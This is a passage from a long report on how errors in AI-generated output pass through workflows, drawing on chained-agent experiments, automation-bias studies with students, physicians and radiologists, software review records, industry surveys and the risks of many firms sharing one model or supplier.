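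In the editing and translation chains, each step receives only the previous step's output, and errors mostly remain. A lead agent that can compare several answers before combining them catches some errors, while a program that just joins the answers catches none. The Beer Game players are in a similar position to the translators because they can't tell from an order whether customers or a nervous wholesaler caused it. In all of these cases, catching errors depends on whether a step has something independent to compare its input with, such as the original document, a tool's result or knowledge from training.

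The instructions probably matter too. Jamshidi and colleagues asked their agents to refine an answer, whereas Laban and colleagues asked their models to split a ledger, without asking them whether the amounts looked right. The studies used different tasks and measures, however, so an experiment that changed only the instruction would be much better evidence.

In an office, the worrying case is a step that can open the original when nothing prompts it to. The purchasing agent could reread the supplier's letter before it orders, but if its instructions are to reorder from the figure in the database, it is in the same position as the Thai translator.

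### What stronger models change

Stronger models clearly make fewer errors, but they may be no better at containing or recovering from the ones they still make. In the editing experiment, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a large loss, compared with 55% of GPT 5.4's. The runs that went wrong lost about the same amount, roughly 50 points with Gemini and 48 with GPT 5.4. The share of lost content that later came back was also about the same for both models, and it was hardly lower for the much older GPT 4.1.

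The supply-chain results are more encouraging. Long and colleagues conclude that weaker models turn small disturbances into expensive swings, while stronger ones can dampen them. If so, stronger models would spread errors less as well as make fewer of them. But the evidence is mostly total cost, which falls whether an agent places fewer bad orders or reacts less strongly to other agents' bad orders.

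If stronger models' errors are mostly wrong content rather than missing content, people at the end of the chain may find each remaining error harder to spot. Laban and colleagues didn't test this on readers. But if people correct a smaller share of the errors they receive, the pass-through rate goes up while the error rate goes down, and a firm could benefit less from a better model than it expects.

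### Limits of the experiments

In ordinary work, people rarely or never do tasks such as translating a news item into Thai 100 times or splitting a ledger only to merge it again. The round trip also can't show which of its two edits caused the damage. It may make the models look better than they are, because in about one edit in six they carried out only part of the instruction, and a partial change is easier to undo.

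Students are a weak benchmark for a claim about running a business, although Long and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experienced managers played the Beer Game about as well as students did. The bigger difference from a real business is that no one in these experiments had anything to lose. A real distributor who received an order for three times the usual amount would probably call the wholesaler to ask why, which the rules of the game forbid.

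Laban and colleagues think models would do worse in real work than in the tests, because real documents are longer and users change their minds halfway through. They may be right about the models, but an office normally keeps the supplier's letter, so a clerk can open it and restore the 21. The models in the experiment had no way to do this.

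## Experiments on people who receive AI output

Keeping the supplier's letter only helps if someone reads it. Researchers have tested how often people make such checks by giving them incorrect machine output. Many of these experiments find automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A clerk who enters the wrong 12 makes an error of commission, because they act on something false that the tool wrote. If the summary also leaves out the letter's notice that the supplier will close for August, a clerk who fails to plan for the closure makes an error of omission. The clerk can catch the wrong figure just by comparing it with the letter, but to catch the missing closure they have to read the letter for things the summary doesn't mention.

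### A flight simulator in the 1990s

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared both kinds of error in 80 students who used a simple flight simulator. The students followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

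Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of those same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Even so, the aid raised the students' overall score from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. They got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about a fifth of events.

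The students who made the most errors tended to believe that the aid had taken over the job of watching for events. This seems to explain the errors better than too much trust in the aid does, because the students underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

Trained pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which researchers reminded pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system gave a false fire message, nearly all of them shut down an engine. The same pilots later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

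### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

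Physicians who received error-free advice chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. These figures are averages over all six cases, though only three had errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered accuracy by 29 to 37 points in the three cases that had them.

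The trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI. Participants were much more likely to make an accurate decision when the AI's advice was correct, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no AI.

Radiologists have been misled even more often, though not by a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

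| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A purchasing clerk's job is easier in one respect, because comparing 12 with 21 takes no expert judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify.

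### Partly accepted errors

People can also accept part of an error. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) ÷ (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the person's final answer. If a buyer expects a part to take 20 days, reads "12" and plans for 16, the weight is 0.5. The buyer moved only halfway towards the wrong figure, but the plan is still five days short of the 21 in the letter. The 16 would also be hard to trace, because it appears in neither the letter nor the summary.

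*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined how 28 pathology experts combined AI predictions with their own estimates. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's predictions. The predictions influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the aided assessments, wrong advice led an expert to change a judgement they had got right alone.

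That 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with the 65% in the flight simulator, which is a share of wrong instructions only.

### People who review AI figures, text and code

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the purchasing workflow. In it, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it.

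The people who had to make corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong figures. In many office programs, too, accepting a figure takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the right one. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor of performance was the participants' attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier. Sceptics found errors more reliably than people who liked automation.

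*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) shows that reviewers can correct a tool's suggestions and still miss what it leaves out. Medical experts marked clinical terms in text, either from scratch or with suggestions that covered 76% of what they should have marked. On a harder set of compound terms, experts with suggestions found a median of 31%, compared with 64% for those without. For example, everyone who worked from scratch marked a blood clot in the heart's right ventricle, but only 46% of those with suggestions did. When a suggested label was wrong, experts took about five seconds longer than those working from scratch, which suggests they were thinking about the label.

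Programmers who review AI code also have to look for problems that nothing on the screen indicates. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. It also reports that developers who found an agent's code hard to review sometimes trusted it because it had passed its tests. Like the purchasing system's check for a number between 1 and 365, tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for.

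### Evidence that experts at work do better

Some of these results may reflect the choice of participants and tasks more than how people generally respond to AI output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Three other studies with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of automation bias.

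A survey that counts studies can't settle this. The experiments with radiologists and pathologists show that experts can be misled at tasks close to their own work, but it would be a mistake to apply a rate measured on online workers to an experienced buyer.

Records from real consultations also give some reason for optimism. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't. A classifier couldn't tell the two sets apart, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's content. The comparison didn't test how physicians responded to planted errors, so it doesn't show how many chatbot errors they would have caught.

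The most encouraging figure comes from doctors' notes made by speech recognition. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, about an eighth of the original rate. A clinician who took part in the conversation knows what was said without relying on the notes, and similar independent knowledge let some AI steps catch errors. The original error rate was also so high that no reviewer could have expected clean notes. Even so, the paper says omissions may be especially hard to spot.

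### Time pressure, volume and rarity

Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts limited time for half of the images. Under time pressure, wrong advice overturned correct judgements no more often, but the resulting errors were larger because people moved further towards the AI's answer. Some earlier studies found that time pressure made people rely more on automation, and others found the opposite. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described becoming less careful: "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Participants also checked less when they thought the stakes were low. This is a reasonable way to save time if they judge the stakes correctly, but a clerk who checks a delivery time may not know that the production plan depends on it. Some participants also started checking less carefully without noticing it at the time.

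No good experiment seems to change only the number of AI outputs a person has to review. Usage data suggest that people check less often as they gain experience, though they don't necessarily stop paying attention. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users did, and also interrupted it more often.

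The rarity of errors matters even more for a workflow, and no experiment seems to have tested it directly either. The flight simulator's aid failed on 12% of events, the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms, and the flawed advice in Pakistan was wrong in half of the cases. A clerk who checks 40 summaries a day from a tool that errs once in 10,000 would see about one error a year. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that in older research, people who monitor for rare signals detect a smaller share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. This suggests that the clerk would do worse than the participants in these experiments.

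Planting many errors keeps these experiments to a practical size. The 22 physicians who received flawed advice saw 66 wrong recommendations in total. With an error rate of 1%, the researchers would have needed 6,600 case readings to produce that many, or about 1,400 hours of physicians' time at 12.5 minutes per reading.

### The first user and the later reader

Almost everyone in these experiments was a first user, who saw the output directly from the tool and knew that a machine had produced it. A later reader, such as a manager who receives a weekly report, sees only the finished document. That reader may not know that AI wrote any of it, and usually doesn't have the source material, such as a supplier's letter.

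Readers can't reliably tell from the text whether AI wrote it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals judged 20 replies to patients, half written by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They recognised 73% of the AI replies but only 50% of the doctors' replies, so when they thought AI had written a reply, they were right about 59% of the time. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer models' text may be harder to recognise.

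This evidence doesn't show whether telling readers that AI wrote a document would make them check it more. Beck and colleagues' results suggest the effect would depend on the reader, since the same label might make a sceptic more cautious but reassure someone who likes automation.

Disclosure could also make people reject good advice. In the experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI's advice was 85% accurate, and their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. A treatment that raised concern about their image made them follow the advice less often, and their performance fell from 80.9% to 78.2%.

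None of these experiments compared the same wrong figure in a chat window and in an official report, so they can't show whether a familiar format makes readers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that fluent, confident wording could plausibly increase automation bias, but that the studies it found hadn't tested this directly either.

### Help from AI, training and interface changes

AI can also catch errors that people would miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several praised the AI for reading the papers' code and finding faults in it. One wrote that a "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". But another, who thought the AI seemed right, admitted to not having read all of the code, and a third had checked the AI's claim with another AI tool, Claude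 Code.

AI can also improve decisions. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 92 physicians worked through five complex cases, and those who could use GPT-4 did significantly better than those with only conventional resources. This is consistent with the trial in Pakistan, because a tool that is usually right can improve average performance and still mislead people when it is wrong, as the simulator's aid did.

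Training has had mixed results. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students used the same simulator, alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no measurable difference, nor did an on-screen prompt to "Verify" or telling students they must check the aid. Students who learned about errors of commission and omission beforehand followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that training can't address every cause of such errors, and that calling them "over-reliance" may lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy.

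Changes to the interface look more promising. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. An AI summary that shows the relevant line of the supplier's letter next to the "12" would probably meet that condition.

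*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning display with 72 physicians. As in the earlier trial, three of the six recommendations, which came from ChatGPT-5.1, contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the display, which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other kinds of language model. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

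The traffic light showed physicians which cases to doubt, rather than just reminding them to be careful. It would presumably work less well if all the models made the same mistake, as they might with an ambiguous date in a supplier's letter.

### What this implies for the pass-through rate

Most of these experiments allow only rough estimates of the pass-through rate because they don't measure it directly. For the students' missed events, the radiologists and the physicians, the table shows how many more people per 100 made a mistake because of the machine's error. The last column multiplies each estimate by 3, the purchasing workflow's fan-out.

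| Evidence | Rough pass-through rate | Spread factor |
|---|---|---|
| Students, wrong instructions | 65% | 2.0 |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 60% | 1.8 |
| Students, unannounced events | 38% | 1.1 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 37% | 1.1 |
| Physicians with ChatGPT | 29–37% | 0.9–1.1 |
| Reviewed speech-recognition notes | 12% | 0.4 |

The spread factors fall on both sides of 1, the threshold above which errors keep multiplying. A firm therefore can't assume that human review will stop errors from spreading, and it would have to measure its own spread factor rather than take one from these studies.

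These rates are for the first people to use the AI's output. A later reader without the supplier's letter might pass on more errors, though a manager who knows the supplier well might pass on fewer. Multiplying the rates of two reviewers would also be risky. If each passed on 40% of errors independently, only 16% would get past both, but pairs in Skitka's study did no better than students working alone.

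The experiments with planted errors also do not show what happens over months of ordinary work. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had 75 minutes, and the students in Skitka's first experiment spent a little over an hour on the main task. Over a longer period, a clerk could learn which letters the tool misreads and catch more errors, or might find no errors for several weeks and stop opening the letters. Bengio and colleagues report that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so a tool that works well in its first month could leave staff less prepared for later errors.

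## Operating records and surveys

Organisations' own records cover months of ordinary work and log what people did whether or not a researcher was watching. Surveys show only what people noticed, remembered and were willing to report, so they miss errors that nobody noticed, though these may leave a trace in the records.

Most of the useful records come from software development, where the tools log nearly every action. A developer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the changed lines. Colleagues can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it. Merging the pull request adds the change to the shared code. If the change proves to be a mistake, a developer can revert it, usually with a new pull request that undoes the old one. In the invented purchasing workflow, merging would be like loading a summary into the database, and reverting would be like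 restoring the previous figure.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months by using AI. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. It supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

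The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI doesn't explain all of this increase. He et al. compared each developer with their own earlier months and with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use, though the effect varied a lot with the statistical method.

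The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and review changed:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

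The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The queue model predicts this pattern for busy reviewers, though some may instead have trusted the AI review.

Careful review also got slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first draft to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The same threshold for all pull requests recovered because more of them skipped careful review, so a manager who watched only the overall figure would have concluded that reviewers had caught up.

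### What a flat revert rate can mean

Despite the thinner review, the code didn't get visibly worse. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was more likely to open a bug fix, but the likelihood of opening a new feature rose about as much, so the extra fixes may just mean the developer was busier. He and colleagues see these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that they can't rule out slower damage.

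A fault shows up as a revert only if someone notices it and undoes the change instead of patching it. Suppose 4% of merged changes are faulty, and developers notice and revert half of them. The revert rate is 2%. If the faulty share doubles to 8% but developers notice and revert only a quarter, the rate is still 2%. It would also be 2% if neither share had changed, so a manager can't tell from the rate alone whether faults have become more common.

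Weaker checking is a realistic possibility because human review declined over the same months. But customers notice a change that crashes the product, regardless of who reviewed it, so the flat rate is evidence against a large rise in obvious faults. It is much weaker evidence about subtle faults, such as code that records a delivery time of 12 days instead of 21.

Developers may also be less likely to revert a change if they find its fault late, because other code depends on it by then. They would patch it instead, and the patch would count as a bug fix. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level at the April 2026 level of AI use, while new features rose to 2.1 times. He and colleagues had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

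The number of faults that people downstream have to deal with can also grow while the fault rate falls. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so reverts as a share of pull requests fell by about a fifth.

The merge rate is similarly ambiguous. He et al. describe it as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share grew from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more bad work, or developers may have abandoned more drafts because drafts had become easy to produce. Some recent pull requests may also still have been open when the data ended.

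The study is therefore strong evidence about output and how review changed. It measures errors only through rough proxies, and it doesn't measure how far any error spread.

### Review in other software projects

Review is also light in public repositories, the online stores where projects keep their code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so 61% is an upper limit on the share that no one looked at.

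*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little or no previous stake in the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. For changes made without AI, the less established contributors waited longer. Someone new to a project is presumably less able to spot a plausible AI mistake in it, so light review of these contributors' AI-assisted changes is a concern.

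AI use does not fully explain why some code gets less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate for those with it was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Contributors with the most automated work, whom the paper calls fleet operators, had a review rate below 30%. But they were already getting less review than other people in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI agents, when their rate was about 50%.

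The records also differ on speed. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others from first human review to merge, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's. The type of work may explain the difference. The second study suggests that agents' pull requests are narrower in scope, whereas the AI-written ones at the company in He and colleagues' study were larger than the rest. He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Neither result shows how carefully reviewers read the code, since a long wait may only mean the reviewer was busy.

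### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the extra output into later stages of work. They combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

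The increases shrank at each later stage, from writing code to releasing software to people using it. For conversational assistants, Quartz (2026) reported 741% more lines of code, 65% more code submitted for review and 20% more finished releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use.

They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In the standard formula, with invented equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

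*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *Y* is output, *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, *Y* is 1. Doubling AI effort alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort can't raise it by more than 26%.

A bottleneck that limits output can also limit the spread of errors. If much of the extra code is never released, its faults don't reach users, and flat total use suggests that the additional apps haven't exposed many more people to faults. This is similar to Maas's exception for slow organisations. But the study's counts of output at successive stages don't show whether the unreleased code was worse than the rest.

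The productivity advice drawn from this research could remove that protection. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers concluded that AI's effect on productivity depends on whether it eases downstream constraints. The company in He and colleagues' study eased one such constraint by sending more code through automated review, so people saw less of it.

### Incident reports and failed tests

The VOID collects reports that operators publish after their software services fail, and its 2024 study examined the part automation played in those incidents. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024), a talk by the head of The VOID, illustrates indirect effects with the sudden loss of India's vultures. Carcasses piled up, other predators multiplied, diseases such as rabies spread, and an estimated 500,000 people died over five years.

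According to Techstrong TV's summary, the study's main claim is that automation plays several roles in incidents and can often make them worse, which agrees with the cockpit research. But incident reports rarely include failures that automation fixed before they became incidents. The study can therefore show how automation contributes to breakdowns, but not whether it causes more than it prevents. It also covers automation in general and dates from before most firms had AI agents.

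Automated tests provide another record. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises CircleCI's analysis of more than 28 million automated runs that build, test and release code. It reports that AI-generated code breaks more often and takes longer to fix. This comes closer to an error rate than reverts do, but CircleCI sells the service that performs these runs, so it benefits if customers worry about untested AI code. A failed test is also an error that the workflow caught. Faults that pass every test are more dangerous downstream, but they are recorded as successes.

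### Developers' answers

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people who work in software. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that AI use goes together with less stable software delivery, meaning roughly that more releases fail or need unplanned repairs. The report had several commercial sponsors. This result is its least welcome for Google, which sells AI coding tools, and so deserves somewhat more trust than a finding in Google's favour.

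DORA estimates, in a passage quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk, that of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who has adopted AI more will report more unstable delivery, but also better code and greater personal effectiveness. Over the previous year, the link between AI and the amount of software delivered had changed from negative to positive, while the link with instability remained. DORA's Harvey told TechTarget that this was no surprise, since teams under pressure tend to improve speed first and stability later.

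Code can get better while releases become less stable if developers release more changes. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure. A team that releases 20 changes a month has an 18% chance of at least one failure that month. If AI reduces the risk per change to 0.7% but the team releases 44 changes, the chance rises to 27%.

Other explanations are possible. Teams with unstable software may adopt AI because they are struggling, and DORA's adjustments may not fully account for this. People who like AI may also overrate the code they write with it. The survey is evidence that users perceive more failures, but it doesn't trace any failure to an AI error.

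### Managers' answers

McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, surveyed 1,993 people between late June and late July 2025 for *The state of AI in 2025* (2025). According to IDM's article *McKinsey*, 51% reported at least one negative consequence from AI use, and 30% reported one from inaccuracy. IT Brief UK adds that the question covered the respondent's organisation over the past year.

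The 30% is the share of respondents who knew of at least one problem, not an error rate. A respondent could answer "yes" because of one wrong figure that a clerk corrected at once, or because of a thousand wrong invoices. In a large organisation, even a very accurate tool will probably cause at least one problem in a year.

Respondents whose organisations gained most from AI reported more negative consequences than others. McKinsey's Alexander Sukharevsky explained to IT Brief UK that these organisations use AI for more critical work. They were also more likely to have defined when a person must validate the output, so they may simply find more of their errors. If so, a firm that improves its checks would report more negative consequences in the next year's survey.

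McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Between December 2025 and January 2026, McKinsey surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations. About 8% reported AI-related incidents, although 74% considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk.

AI is unlikely to have become so much safer in the roughly six months between the two surveys. Respondents probably took "incident" to mean something the organisation formally recorded, while "negative consequence" also covers everyday mistakes. A risk manager may never hear about a wrong delivery time that a buyer corrected. The 8% is only about 40 organisations, so the survey's more detailed results about incidents are fragile. Almost 60% of those affected, or about 24 organisations, rated the incident response as only satisfactory or worse.

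For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 and weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. The report lists which AI risks organisations were trying to reduce, but gives no rate of harm to compare with the previous year's 51%.

The survey answers differed by seniority. The survey asked people who use AI in their jobs, "which of the following describe your experience?" Among middle managers and staff without management duties, 47% chose at least one negative effect, such as stress, mental fatigue or being overwhelmed by the volume of AI output, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. Executives and senior managers made up 72% of the people who answered this question, so the overall results gave less weight to the people who handle AI output every day and are most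 likely to see its errors.

### Disagreements between records and surveys

DORA's respondents reported more instability, while reverts in He and colleagues' records stayed flat. The two may measure different things, because a service can fail for hours without anyone reverting a pull request. A developer might restart a server or write a patch instead, as engineers often do in outages like Amazon's. He and colleagues also studied a single company with generous AI budgets and many new repositories, which they consider a nearly ideal setting. Their result is still a reason not to assume that DORA's association holds at every firm.

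Survey answers about productivity are more favourable than operating records. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating profit. Demirer and colleagues' records show a similar gap between code written and software released. Someone who finishes a draft in half the time has good reason to feel productive, even if a colleague spends the afternoon correcting it. Some of the work of correcting an AI error may therefore fall on someone who wasn't using AI, and a survey of AI users will tend to miss it.

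A survey could instead ask colleagues how often they had received faulty AI-made work and how long they spent fixing it. Their answers would measure one step in the spread of errors. They would miss any faults that the recipients didn't notice, and recipients might blame AI for ordinary careless work.

### The missing detection delay

None of these sources measures how long errors stay hidden across a whole workflow. The closest is He and colleagues' test of bug fixes, which used windows of 7 and 14 days. Those windows would catch a fault that stops the product from starting but miss an error in a calculation run at the end of each quarter.

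Invented citations in court filings and scientific papers should be easier to study than most AI errors. Anyone can check whether a cited work exists, and the document and its correction usually both have dates. Researchers could use those dates to measure how long each error went undetected, but only for citations that someone checked. To calculate an error rate, they would also need to know how many documents people had written with AI. The measured delay would also end when someone found the false citation in one document, even though other people may already have copied it.

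Even a firm that carefully dated all its known errors would probably underestimate how long errors take to find. Suppose people find half of an AI tool's errors after 5 days and the other half after 200. If the firm examines its records 100 days after introducing the tool, every error it knows about took 5 days to find, although the true average is 102.5 days. If the firm put 5 days into the exposure formula, along with the 2 days it needs to stop the tool, it would underestimate its exposure by a factor of about 15.

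A better measurement would start with a random sample of outputs rather than the errors people happened to find. Staff would compare each output with its source, record when the tool made any error, and trace which later documents had used it and whether anyone had already noticed. Software firms could do much of this now, because their tools link each change to its author, date and later edits. A purchasing department would first have to start keeping suppliers' letters with the summaries and recording which reports and orders used each summary.

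## Studies of shared models and suppliers

Unconnected workflows can fail together in two ways. A supplier they all depend on may stop working or change its model. Or the same model, or several similar ones, may make the same mistake in all of them while the supplier is working normally. Customers usually notice an outage quickly, but a shared mistake can stay hidden at every firm that has it. A firm can learn how often its AI tool errs by sampling its own outputs, but it can't learn this way that 50 other firms have stored the same wrong figure because they use the same tool.

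### Dependence on a few suppliers

Suppose 100 manufacturers each use an AI tool that is out of service on 1% of working days. If each has its own supplier, about one manufacturer is without its tool on a typical day. If they all share one supplier, all the tools work on 99 days out of 100 and all fail on the other. The average number of failures is the same, but when all the tools fail at once, the manufacturers may all turn to the same backup tool, which may not be able to handle the demand. Many unrelated websites failed together during the outage at the internet company Cloudflare because they all relied on it.

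An update to a shared model can also reach every customer at once. If the update makes a tool treat working days as calendar days, the error starts at all 100 manufacturers on the same day, though none of them caused it.

The best figures on concentration come from finance, because supervisors ask firms which suppliers they use. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, summarises several such surveys in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). In Britain, third parties had implemented 33% of financial firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model providers accounted for 44% of all the model providers firms named, up from 18%, and the top three cloud providers accounted for about three quarters of cloud use. But firms rated only about 16% of these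 third-party uses as highly material, so an outage in 2024 would mostly have affected less important work.

The Board also cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages coincided with differences in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Few such effects have been observed. Enough investors apparently relied on ChatGPT for its outages to be detectable in market data, though that doesn't mean the outages did harm.

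A British scheme gives authorities powers over suppliers critical to the financial system, but in April 2026 the government had not yet named any. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the government expected to choose the first that year.

### Why a second opinion may add little

Like a second human reviewer, a second AI checker helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose an AI tool has produced 1,000 wrong summaries, and two AI checkers each miss 10% of them. The chance that both miss an error is

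*q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the miss rate and *r* is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same errors.

| Correlation | Errors that get past both checkers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the number of errors that remain. The firm can't see this from the checkers' individual miss rates, which are 10% in every row.

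When many organisations rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that grows a single crop. The usual worry is a shock, such as a disease that kills the whole crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even without a shock, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

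In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or a shared algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

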